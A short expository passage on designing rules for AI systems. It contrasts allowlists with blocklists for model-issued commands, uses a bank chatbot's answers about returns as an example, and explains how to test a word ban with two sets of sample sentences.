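Rules work best where people can state the purpose exactly. Maghera and colleagues could exclude division by zero from C programs because the error has a precise definition. When a model issues commands, a list of permitted ones is safer than a list of banned ones, because it also blocks commands that nobody thought of. A bank could likewise restrict its chatbot's answers about returns to a few approved sentences. This prevents paraphrases that evade the rule, but the chatbot can then say nothing else about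 returns.

A developer can measure how well a ban matches its purpose with two sets of test sentences. Harmful sentences without the banned words, such as "You can count on this profit", show how much the rule misses. Harmless sentences with those words, such as "Returns are not guaranteed", show how much good text it blocks.
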